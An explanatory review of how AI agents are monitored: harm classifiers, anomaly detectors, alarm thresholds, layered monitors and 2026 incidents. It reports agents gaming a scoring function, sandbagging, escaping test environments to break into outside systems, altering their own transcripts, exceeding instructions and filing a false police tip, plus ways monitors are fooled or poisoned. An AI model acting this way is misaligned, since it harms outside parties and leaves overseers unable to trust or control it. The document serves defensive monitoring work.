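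SAFE's results are therefore good evidence that labelled failures help a monitor detect failures on new tasks, but they don't show that it would catch a new kind of failure, because nobody checked which kinds appeared in both training and test. FAIL-Detect's results show that a one-class detector can catch failures it has no examples of, but only on tasks it was trained on. The studies that did remove kinds of harm from a classifier's training used single prompts and did not compare the classifier with a one-class detector.

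The missing experiment would vary both the type of failure and the task. A tester could sort robot failures into drops, freezes and missed grasps, train a classifier without the drops, and fit a one-class detector to successes alone. The tester would then run both on drops in familiar and new tasks, using successes on the same tasks as the harmless cases. The 390 failures recorded for *SAFE* on a real robot might be enough for a first attempt, once somebody had labelled how each one went wrong. For software agents, a tester could leave unauthorised access out of the labels and hold back a few ordinary jobs, such as tax filing or travel booking, from training to see whether each monitor wrongly flags unfamiliar but harmless work.

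## Setting alarm thresholds when failures are rare and normal behaviour changes

Test sets for monitors often contain about as many failures as harmless runs. In deployment almost every run is harmless, so a false positive rate that looks small in a test can produce more false alarms than reviewers can check.

### Ten failures in a million runs

Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a day, ten of which are serious failures, and its monitor catches six of the ten with a false positive rate of 5%. The monitor also flags about 50,000 harmless runs, so only about one alarm in 8,300 points to a serious failure. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, one day's alarms would require more than 500 reviewers working eight hours each.

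At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms. If it still catches six failures, one alarm in 168 points to a real failure, and eleven people could check all the alarms. The false positive rate would have to fall to six in a million for half of the alarms to point to real failures.

With base rate b, recall R and false positive rate F, the share of alarms that are right is

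bR / [bR + (1 − b)F]

When failures are this rare, the share of alarms that are real failures is roughly bR/F, where b is the failure rate, R is recall and F is the false alarm rate. Raising recall from 60% to 100% increases that share by a factor of 1.7 at most, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% increases it by a factor of 50.

Detectors also miss more failures at a stricter threshold, some far more than others. In the Gaussian example, lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% cuts the classifier's detection rate for known harms from 91% to 46%. The distance detector's detection rate for the new harm at distance 4 falls from 96% to 66% with two measurements, and from 29% to about 3% with 100.

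Stefan Axelsson made the base-rate argument about computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), and extended it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Axelsson imagined a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them break-ins. If a detector caught both and had a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be correct. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Studies of control rooms in power stations and paper mills suggested to Axelsson that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. In the published tests that Axelsson reviewed, the anomaly detectors had false alarm rates at least ten times too high, while the best detector built on known attacks came close to the required rate.

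### Comparing monitors at the same review budget

Suppose the company can review 1,000 runs a day. Monitor A catches six of the ten failures at a false positive rate of 5%, and monitor B catches three at 0.1%. B raises about 1,000 alarms a day, so the reviewers can check nearly all of them and find three failures. A raises about 50,000, and if the reviewers pick 1,000 of those at random, they find one failure every eight days or so. They would do better to read A's 1,000 highest-scoring runs, but we can't tell from A's recall at a 5% false positive rate how many failures are among those. A fair comparison sets both thresholds to produce 1,000 alarms and then counts the failures caught.

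AUROC can't replace that comparison. If one monitor caught every failure at a false positive rate of 0.1% and another caught none, this would account for at most 0.001 of the difference between their AUROCs.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a severe case among monitors that read an agent's activations. The agent had just read a tool result containing an attacker's instructions, and the monitor had to predict whether it would carry them out. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922. At a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. It raised no false alarms either, so the threshold was simply too high for the test data. (Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and treats the test as slightly too small.)

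A detector can become more useful even as its AUROC falls. In another of Gao's tests, a probe predicted whether a model would refuse a request. Training it to do well only at false positive rates up to 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold its recall rose from 78% to 81% and its false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao calls this exploratory, and the same approach made recall worse at 5%, where it dropped from 72% to 57%.

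The alarm budget also has to be set per run, because false alarms on single steps add up. With a 5% false positive rate per step, a monitor flags 40% of harmless ten-step runs if the steps are independent. Setting the threshold on each run's highest step score avoids this.

### AI auditors on agent logs

Language models can do much of the reading, which makes it practical to review more logs. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested how well models do this on MALT, a collection of agent logs from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Human reviewers had labelled a subset of the logs for misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson reran METR's earlier tests with the two models METR had used and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8.

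At a 5% false positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on its task, and around 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. In one reward hacking log, OpenAI's o3 edited the function that scored its work so that it would always pass, and every auditor flagged it. Most sandbagging cases were artificial, because researchers had told a model to sabotage its task and then edited those instructions out of its reasoning. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the logs.

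These are good results for known kinds of misbehaviour, but a 5% false-positive rate still means 50,000 false alarms in a million runs. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors don't suit settings where someone has to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

That second use works because an operator can correct for the auditor's errors. If an auditor flags a share f of all runs, the share that are failures is

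(f − F) / (R − F)

If an auditor flags 80% of failures (R) and 5% of other runs (F), then an overall flag rate of 12.5% implies that 10% of runs are failures. But this estimate is unreliable when failures are very rare. With ten failures in a million runs, the auditor flags about 50,008 runs on average, compared with 50,000 if there were none. An error of 0.01 percentage points in F changes the count by 100, far more than the ten failures do.

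Reading transcripts also costs money. Hall and Thompson report that METR spent roughly $400,000 on model use investigating an incident that left about 1,300 transcripts, some millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments. METR also warned that one of its auditing models often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing.

### Setting a threshold from normal runs

A builder can control the false positive rate without a single example of failure. Conformal prediction does this by comparing each new run with a set of normal ones. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the standard procedure:

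1. Split the normal runs into two parts. Fit the detector to the first part and then leave it unchanged.
2. Score every run in the second part, the calibration set.
3. Score the new run, and count the calibration runs that score at least as high.
4. Compute p = (count + 1) / (n + 1), where n is the size of the calibration set.
5. Raise an alarm if p is no higher than α, the false positive rate the operator will accept.

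For example, a calibration set might have 19 runs, with 2.1, 2.6 and 3.4 as the three highest scores. A new run that scores 3.0 ranks second among the 20, so p = 2/20 = 0.10 and, with α = 5%, the monitor raises no alarm. A new run that scores 3.9 instead ranks first, so p = 1/20 = 0.05 and the monitor raises an alarm. If that run is normal and comes from the same source as the 19, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first.

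With fewer than 19 calibration runs, p can't be as low as 5%, so a monitor with that threshold can never raise an alarm. *ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents that help plan machine maintenance, states the same minimum. A threshold of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration runs, and a threshold of six in a million requires about 167,000.

Even with the minimum of 19 runs, a builder can't count on a 5% false positive rate, because the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn. For a single set of 19, the true rate exceeds 5% about 38% of the time (0.95¹⁹). Gao calculates that a builder needs 59 independent runs to be 95% sure that the rate is at most 5%. The same calculation for 0.1% gives 2,995. Ten attempts at one task count for much less than ten different tasks, because the attempts aren't independent. One of Gao's tests, with an agent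 using a web browser, had only 23 independent harmless tasks for calibration, too few for Gao's procedure to set a threshold at either 5% or 10%.

These steps don't measure how many failures the monitor will catch. A detector that assigned random scores would pass all of them and keep its false alarms at 5%, but it would catch only 5% of failures. *PrefixGuard* (2026) tests monitors that warn of failure before a run is over. With thresholds set for 10% false alarms, 25 of 48 versions of the monitor raised no alarm on any test run. These versions sorted runs into a few risk levels, and so many successful runs reached the top level that raising alarms even at that level alone would have exceeded the 10% limit. On the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench, one version caught 84% of failures with 9% false alarms, but on two other benchmarks no version caught more than about a third of failures.

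Operators may care more about the share of alarms that are false than about the share of normal runs flagged. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the share of false alarms at a tolerated level, α. It sorts the day's m p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k runs. With a million runs, α = 50% and 1,000 calibration runs, the procedure will usually flag nothing. The lowest possible p-value is about 0.001, so around 2,000 runs would need to have that value, and on average only about 1,000 normal runs do.

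### When normal behaviour changes

The false alarm bound depends on new normal runs resembling the calibration runs. *ConfGuard* notes that they have to match as whole runs. Agents' runs change whenever customers bring new tasks, someone connects a new tool or the developer updates the model. Robotics researchers face the same limit. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calls the bound approximate when the calibration runs come from familiar tasks and the test runs come from unfamiliar ones, and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) says worn hardware and drifting sensors also weaken it.

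A small change can dominate the alarm log. Suppose a monitor has a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 1% of the million daily runs start using a new tool. If the monitor flags half of those, it raises 5,000 extra false alarms a day, five times as many as everything else together. (LumiMAS flagged an even larger share after its agents got the weather tool.)

In Gao's test with the attacker's instructions, thresholds meant to allow a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% for the two main activation-based monitors. If the true rate were 10%, a result as high as 18.7% would occur by chance less than once in 500 tests. Even when the overall rate is acceptable, the rate for one type of case can be much higher. A monitor that used only visible text flagged 2.7% of the harmless cases overall, but 14.3% of those involving the messaging service Slack.

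When only the mix of familiar tasks has changed, the operator can reweight the calibration set. If tax filing has grown from 10% of runs to 30%, for example, each tax run in the set counts as three runs and every other run counts as 0.78 (70% divided by 90%). Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that this works only where the old and new runs overlap. Reweighting does not help when an agent uses a tool that appears in none of the calibration runs.

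In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) separately measured how changes in prompts affect a classifier's threshold and its ranking. They trained the classifier to recognise harmful prompts from attention inside Llama 3.1 8B, which is how strongly the model draws on one part of a text while processing another. They then tested it on rewritten and translated prompts and on WildJailbreak, a separate collection of adversarially worded prompts.

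| Test prompts | AUROC | F1, original threshold | F1, threshold reset with labels from the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 0.985 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| Paraphrased | 0.858 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| Translated into French | 0.778 | 0.688 | 0.749 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.559 | 0.664 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that thresholds fail before rankings do. The F1 scores exaggerate this failure, because F1 depends on the share of harmful prompts, which differs between the collections. When they weighted harmful and harmless prompts equally, a threshold chosen on the original source scored 0.790 on WildJailbreak, close to the best possible 0.796.

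The test that set thresholds using only harmless prompts is more convincing, and closer to what the builder of a one-class detector would do. It used 500 harmless prompts to set a threshold for a 1% false positive rate. The actual rate was 1.2% on new prompts from the same source. On WildJailbreak it was 0.2%, and the classifier caught only 3% of the harmful prompts, while a well-placed threshold would have caught 25%. On another collection, the thresholds set for false positive rates of 0.1% and 1% were higher than every score, so the filter blocked nothing.

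Some changes also destroy the ranking. When Luo and colleagues encoded all the prompts, for example by shifting every letter along the alphabet, AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52. That is close to chance, so no threshold would reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.89, because the classifier could respond to the encoding itself.

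The paper's title refers to another fault, which is that the classifier tended to score successful attacks lower than failed ones. Among 100 harmful prompts disguised as jailbreaks, 27 got a harmful answer from Llama. The classifier separated those 27 from the 73 that failed with an AUROC of only 0.220, and at a 5% threshold it blocked 42.5% of the failed attacks but 14.8% of the successful ones. It had learned to recognise harmful requests, not to predict which would succeed. A second classifier, which used the same internal signals but learned from actual outcomes, had an AUROC of 0.930. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 27 successes and an AI judge decided what counted as one, but the first classifier's AUROC was still 0.220 under a second judge that accepted only 14 of them.

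### Finding the fault in the alarm logs

A fall in alarms can mean that the agents are behaving better or that the monitor has stopped working. On WildJailbreak, false alarms fell to a fifth of the intended rate, which an operator might easily have welcomed. Operators can tell which has happened by adding known failures to the day's runs and checking how the monitor scores them, and by reading some of the runs it didn't flag.

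| Fault | What the logs show | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Scores have moved up or down but still rank runs correctly | The alarm rate jumps or drops soon after a change, while planted failures still score above normal runs | Recalibrate the threshold on reviewed normal runs from the new setting |
| A new kind of harmless work looks suspicious | Alarms pile up on one tool, customer or model, and reviewers dismiss nearly all of them | Review a sample of those runs and refit the detector with the harmless ones included |
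| Scores no longer separate failures from normal runs | Planted failures score no higher than normal runs, whatever the alarm rate | Refit using different measurements, since a new threshold won't help |
| The labels describe the wrong thing | Alarms match the label, but incidents that come to light in other ways had low scores | Relabel past runs by what actually happened and retrain |

Planted failures can only be of known kinds, so a monitor that catches them may still miss a new one.

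An operator can also watch the p-values for drift. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a running total that starts at 1 and, in one version, is multiplied by 0.5/√p after every run. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 1 halves it. Three values of 0.01 in a row would raise it from 1 to 125. If nothing has changed, the chance that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, so reaching 100 is good evidence of a change. The 1% limit holds only approximately when every p-value comes from the same fixed calibration set. This version grows only when runs look more unusual than before, so it would have missed the change on WildJailbreak, where harmless prompts looked less suspicious.

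### When a failure spreads into the normal set

Recalibrating and refitting both need recent normal runs. The quickest way to get them is to assume last month's runs were normal, which is reasonable while only ten in a million fail. But agents that share a model can fail in the same way, so a failure may occur in thousands of runs before anyone recognises it.

Suppose a failure reaches 0.2% of runs, or 2,000 a day, and the detector scores all 2,000 above every normal run. If the operator keeps the old threshold, alarms rise from 1,000 a day to about 3,000, and somebody will probably investigate. If the operator instead resets the threshold every day to flag the top 0.1% of recent runs, the monitor still raises 1,000 alarms a day and misses half of the failures. Once the failure reaches 1% of runs, the monitor still raises 1,000 alarms a day but misses nine in ten failures.

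Refitting a one-class detector on those runs, or retraining a harm classifier with them labelled harmless, can do more damage because it also changes the scores. Planted copies of the failure may then score low too. Axelsson warned in 2000 that an attacker could deliberately do this to an anomaly detector.

Delaying a refit gives incidents time to surface, but a one-month delay would still have put the Medicare breach run in the normal set, because OpenAI took almost eight weeks to document the breach. A better safeguard is to run the old detector alongside the new one and, before switching over, have people read a sample of the runs that only the old one flags. Most will probably involve a new tool or customer and can go into the normal set. If many show agents doing the same thing without permission, the operator has found a failure that the refit would have hidden.

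## Running both approaches in a deployed monitor

Reviewers can read only a small fraction of an agent's runs, so an operator with both kinds of detector must decide how to respond to each one's alarms. A high score from a good harm classifier usually means that a run resembles a harm somebody has already described, which is reason enough to stop the agent. A high anomaly score more often comes from a new tool or a new customer, so it is better used to choose which runs people read next.

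### Combining the two detectors

A combined monitor can work like this:

1. Score every run with both detectors.
2. If the harm score passes its threshold, pause the agent and alert the security team.
3. If only the anomaly score passes its threshold, let the agent carry on and put the run in a review queue. Group near-identical runs, and have people read a few from each group.
4. Add a random sample of the runs that neither detector flagged.
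5. Have reviewers label each run harmful or harmless, and note which permission a harmful one exceeded.
6. Retrain the classifier on the labels, and refit the anomaly detector with the confirmed harmless runs included.

Grouping saves a lot of work when a new tool sets off thousands of similar alarms, but reviewers can miss a harmful run grouped with similar harmless ones. Under step 3, some harm will also occur before anyone reads about it. For irreversible actions, such as transferring money, an operator might pause the agent based on the anomaly score too. Runs can also reach the queue without a detector flagging them, for example because of signs in users' reactions, which Sheahan (2026) uses in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* to find failures nobody listed.

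The two-measurement Gaussian example shows the downside of combining the two approaches. Suppose the operator splits the 5% false alarm budget, setting each detector to flag 2.5% of normal runs, and reviews every run that either one flags.

| Group of runs | Classifier alone | Distance detector alone | Both, half the budget each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known harm at (3,0) | 91% | 77% | 86% |
| New harm at (0,4) | 5% | 96% | 92% |
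| Harmless new task at (0,−4) | 5% | 96% | 92% |
| Familiar normal runs | 5% | 5% | 4.3% |

The pair catches five percentage points less of the known harm and 87 points more of the new one. It also raises nearly all of the distance detector's false alarms on the harmless new task, so those alarms should go to a queue and not stop the agent. With 100 measurements the tradeoff is much worse, because the distance detector on half the budget catches only about 20% of the new harm.

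### Learning from a few labelled anomalies

At first, reviewers will have found only a handful of failures, too few to train an ordinary classifier. Researchers have looked for ways to give an anomaly detector a little information about what anomalies look like.

In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich trained detectors on normal data together with a large, varied collection of other data. They hoped the detectors would learn signs of foreignness that carry over to kinds of data outside the collection. For a network that sorts images into classes, they added a term to the loss:

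L = L_normal + λ L_outlier

L_outlier is lowest when the network spreads its probability evenly over all classes, so training discourages confident predictions on foreign images. The method improved detection of foreign data from other sources, and it reduced density models' tendency to assign higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the photographs they had trained on.

This amounts to choosing an explicit background density, as Le Lan and Dinh recommend. The choice is awkward for agents because the easiest outside runs to collect come from other companies' agents, and nearly all of those runs are harmless. A detector trained to score them as anomalous would get better at flagging behavior that is unfamiliar but harmless.

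Lukas Ruff and colleagues used labelled anomalies directly in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019), which introduced a method called Deep SAD. A network φ turns each example into a point, and training adds up a penalty that depends on the point's distance from a fixed centre c:

- for a normal or unlabelled example, ‖φ(x) − c‖²
- for a labelled anomaly, η / ‖φ(x) − c‖²

The anomaly score is the squared distance from the point c. In training, doubling that distance quadruples the loss for a normal example and cuts it to a quarter for a labelled anomaly, and the constant η sets how much weight the labelled examples get. Because normal data must still cluster around c, the detector has some basis for flagging anomalies that resemble none of the labelled ones. In one set of experiments, Ruff and colleagues treated one class of images as normal, took labelled anomalies from a single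 other class, and tested on anomalies from all nine remaining classes. A few labels helped even though eight of the nine kinds of anomaly had none, and an ordinary classifier was more vulnerable to the unlabelled kinds.

That is encouraging for the combined procedure, although a picture of a different object is more obviously anomalous than an agent that exceeds its permissions.

*ADBench* (2022), by Songqiao Han and colleagues, compared 30 detection algorithms on 57 datasets. No unsupervised algorithm was statistically better than the rest. With labels for 1% of the anomalies, most methods that combine labelled and unlabelled data beat the best unsupervised one. The labelled anomalies came from the same datasets as those in the test, so much of the gain probably came from catching more anomalies of the kinds already labelled. Chen and colleagues repaired their text detector with 1% labels,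 and that result has the same limitation. In ADBench's controlled tests, which used one type of anomaly at a time, the best unsupervised method for that type could beat methods that had labels.

### Anomalies as training data at Sophos

The security company Sophos tried using anomaly detection to find training examples for a classifier of computer commands, rather than to raise alarms (Gelman and Bergeron, *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25*). The classifier has to tell an administrator's odd but legitimate command from an attacker's.

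Companies can easily label common, simple commands as harmless in bulk, so these fill the training set, and the classifier then treats rare and complicated commands as malicious. To correct this, the researchers ran three anomaly detectors throughout January 2025 on Sophos's data, about 50 million different commands a day. One isolates points by splitting the data at random, one measures distance from cluster centres, and one uses reconstruction error. The researchers removed near-duplicates among the anomalies, had OpenAI's o3-mini label the rest harmful or harmless, and added the harmless ones to the classifier's training data. A cheaper version used 4 million commands a day and text embeddings instead of hand-designed features.

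They tried this with two existing training sets, one labelled by simple text-matching rules and one that also drew on customer cases and other sources. These are the AUROCs:

| Training data | Incidents labelled by experts | Commands from the next three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed sources | 0.614 | 0.998 |
| Mixed sources + anomalies from all data | 0.894 | 0.999 |
| Mixed sources + anomalies from the sample | 0.806 | 0.999 |
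| Simple rules | 0.707 | 0.999 |
| Simple rules + anomalies from all data | 0.769 | 0.999 |
| Simple rules + anomalies from the sample | 0.708 | 1.000 |

On the expert-labelled incidents, the mixed-source classifier misranked 39 of every 100 pairs before the change and about 11 afterwards. The test on the following three weeks would not have shown this improvement, because every version looked nearly perfect there. Adding the sampled anomalies to the rule-based set, however, brought no real gain.

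Gelman and Bergeron attribute the gain to the variety of the harmless anomalies. They may well be right, but they report no comparison with the same number of randomly chosen harmless commands, so part of the gain could come from extra data of any sort. They also set out to lower the false positive rate, but they report AUROC instead.

They also found that almost 100% of o3-mini's "harmless" labels were correct, and analysts confirmed this on a week of anomalies. But if one anomaly in a thousand is malicious, a labeller that calls everything harmless is right 99.9% of the time. For agent runs, the number of rare failures the labeller misses would be more useful, because each missed failure enters the training data as an example of acceptable work.

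The Sophos method can help catch unforeseen failures even though it adds no new kind of harm to the classifier's labels. A classifier that mistakes fewer odd but harmless runs for harmful ones can use a lower threshold for the same number of false alarms, and the lower threshold may catch harms that only partly resemble the known ones.

### Checking the runs that raised no alarm

If reviewers read only flagged runs, a failure that both detectors score low never gets a label, so retraining can't correct the mistake and the monitor's record doesn't show it. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged runs can catch these failures because selection doesn't depend on a run's score.

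If a share p of the unflagged runs are failures, the chance that n randomly chosen ones include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p = 3/n

If reviewers read 50,000 unflagged runs and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate among unflagged runs is below 60 per million (3/50,000).

That guarantee is weak for the amount of reading it requires. At the company with a million runs a day, the monitor catches six of ten serious failures and misses about four per million runs. A sample of 50,000 therefore contains 0.2 missed failures on average, and 82% of such samples contain none, so finding none hardly distinguishes this monitor from a perfect one. Reviewers would have to read 750,000 runs to bring the upper limit on the rate of missed failures down to four per million. Even 50,000 runs take about 4,200 hours at five minutes each,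 and a team that reads 1,000 a day needs 50 days.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure in the sample. If they recognise only a share s of failures, the limit becomes 3/(ns), so at s = 50% it doubles to 120 per million. Operators can estimate s for known failures by planting some in the sample. Nobody knows s for unforeseen failures, and it could be low because reviewers may be looking for the wrong thing.

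Random audits are much better at finding frequent failures than rare ones. If reviewers read 1% of unflagged runs, a failure has to occur 69 times before there is an even chance that they have read one case, and 299 times before the chance reaches 95%. If a break-in happens only once, the chance that they read it is 1%. Operators can improve the odds for the most harmful failures by reading a larger share of the runs that could do the most damage. They can then weight the failures they find to estimate the total. If they read 10% of the runs that can transfer money and 1% of the others, each failure found in the first group counts as ten and each one in the second group as a hundred.

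Some operators can't read their customers' runs because contracts or privacy rules forbid it. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested a substitute in which a second model reads each input along with a guard model's decision and predicts whether the decision is wrong. They gave GPT-5.4 ten labelled examples from other datasets and tested it on a held-out dataset, repeating this for each of 13 datasets and three guard models. On average, it caught 57% to 73% of a guard's mistakes, and 54% to 75% of the decisions it flagged were actually wrong, depending on the guard and the prompting method. Results varied widely between datasets.

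The simplest explanation is that GPT-5.4 is a better judge than the small guard models, which were wrong on 31% to 42% of these inputs. Its warnings would be less reliable with a guard that is rarely wrong. Where privacy rules also kept models from reading the text, the checker received only a noisy numerical representation of each input and caught 14% to 29% of the mistakes.

### OpenAI's layered monitor

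The internal monitoring system that OpenAI described on 29 October 2026 has four layers before the human response: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

The early layers appear to depend on someone having already labelled or described a harm, as probes and LLM judges usually do. The later layers examine activity already under suspicion more closely. OpenAI lists no separate layer for detecting novelty. A capable reviewer or investigator may still recognise a harm that its instructions omit, but only if the run reaches that stage.

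How many failures a layered monitor catches depends on how its layers connect. If two detectors run in parallel and either can raise an alarm, a failure goes undetected only when both miss it. In a sequence, each detector examines only what the previous one passes on, so a failure goes undetected if any detector misses it. Three layers in sequence that each catch 90% of the failures they receive catch 73% overall. Running the layers in sequence saves a great deal of computing, because those that need the most computing process very little of the data. However, a new kind of failure that the probes miss would never reach the models that might recognize it.

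If a layer passes on a random share of the runs it doesn't flag, say 1%, then any run containing a failure has at least a 1% chance of reaching the next layer, however strange the failure is. Judging a layered monitor therefore requires knowing that share as well as the layers' accuracy.

OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the monitoring. Recorded incidents are already known, so the audits are the most likely of these methods to find an unforeseen failure.

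A developer can describe a harm broadly, as OpenAI did for an earlier monitor. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this monitor, which oversees a model built to work alone for very long periods. The monitor reads the whole run so far and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and ask the user to look. OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved before, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. OpenAI judged all the misses to be low in severity. The first version was deliberately cautious. OpenAI has since been tuning it to interrupt less, but gives no false positive rate.

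### How the failures of 2026 were discovered

| Failure | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model posts results publicly against instructions | Monitored trial use inside the company |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July | Not through OpenAI's monitor of written reasoning, which was not running |
| Claude models break into three organisations' systems | Retrospective search of transcripts, July |
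| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems, January | Retrospective work on transcripts, August |
| Claude sends police a false tip about a homicide, 18 July | Anthropic's own test logs, 28 September |

The case of the long-running model is the one clear success for monitoring agents as they work. The model was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service, but it was working on a public contest whose rules call for submissions through GitHub, a code-sharing site, and it submitted there. OpenAI says that limited, monitored use exposed this and other failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed, but it doesn't distinguish what software flagged from what employees noticed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and restored limited access once the new safeguards were in place.

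Several contestants found the submission before OpenAI closed it and used its technique in their own entries. They saw it as a good idea, because nothing in the submission showed that the agent had been told to keep it private. A reviewer who sees an agent's output without its instructions lacks the same information.

In September, OpenAI committed to reporting such cases regularly when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. By contrast with the trial use, OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by searching old runs.

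Agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running. This is a good argument for switching monitors on. It is weaker evidence of how well live monitoring catches unforeseen failures, because OpenAI made the assessment after it knew what had happened.

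The investigation also showed that a retrospective search can't recover some evidence. METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from the agents' transcripts, and METR found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so operators should keep logs where agents can't write to them. As far as Henry could find in the published reports, nobody had read the main model's activations during the incident, and afterwards neither METR nor OpenAI's researchers could query the model. An operator who wants to use probes on past runs has to save the activations or keep the model available.

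Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published nine days after OpenAI disclosed its breach, reports three break-ins that Anthropic found by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. In the evaluations, Claude had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but somebody had left the internet connected by mistake. In August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, in a set of transcripts the search had overlooked.

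Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude read those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The four involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million, so a random sample of 50,000 would have had roughly one chance in 1,400 of including any of them. The search could find them because Anthropic by then knew what to look for, and Claude was in effect an LLM judge applying a rule that nobody had thought to write in January.

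Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The cyberattack classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents, and auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two. New monitors that read the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the most serious incident, in which Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. They missed it because they accepted Claude's claim that it was in a simulation. Again, the monitors' builders knew about the incidents by the time of the test.

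These break-ins are also the year's best case for anomaly detection. An exercise with no internet access should produce no outside traffic, so an alarm on the first connection would have needed no examples of harm and no model of normal work. Sommer and Paxson recommended using anomaly detection in narrow settings like this one. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so an early alarm could have left people time to act. It would also have exposed the faulty setup. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar asked whether anyone had noticed unexpected outbound traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. The office noted that Anthropic had not addressed the question the first time.

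The false police tip would have been harder for either approach to catch. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups it with other cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms, ran commands on outside servers or reached restricted data, all with minimal real-world impact. Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, it wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description.

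Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. A judge working from that list could easily have passed the run. Even a rule against exceeding the user's request might not have applied, since the request was to perform tasks on whatever page came up. The judge would have needed a more general question, such as whether the action could mislead or hurt someone outside the test. An anomaly detector fitted to the same project would have learned to treat visiting unrelated pages and filling in forms as normal, because agents there did both routinely.

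The recipients didn't notice the tip either. The notification email went to spam, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them. It had been in their records for more than eleven weeks by then. Anthropic has since built tooling that blocked every case from its October report in testing. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.
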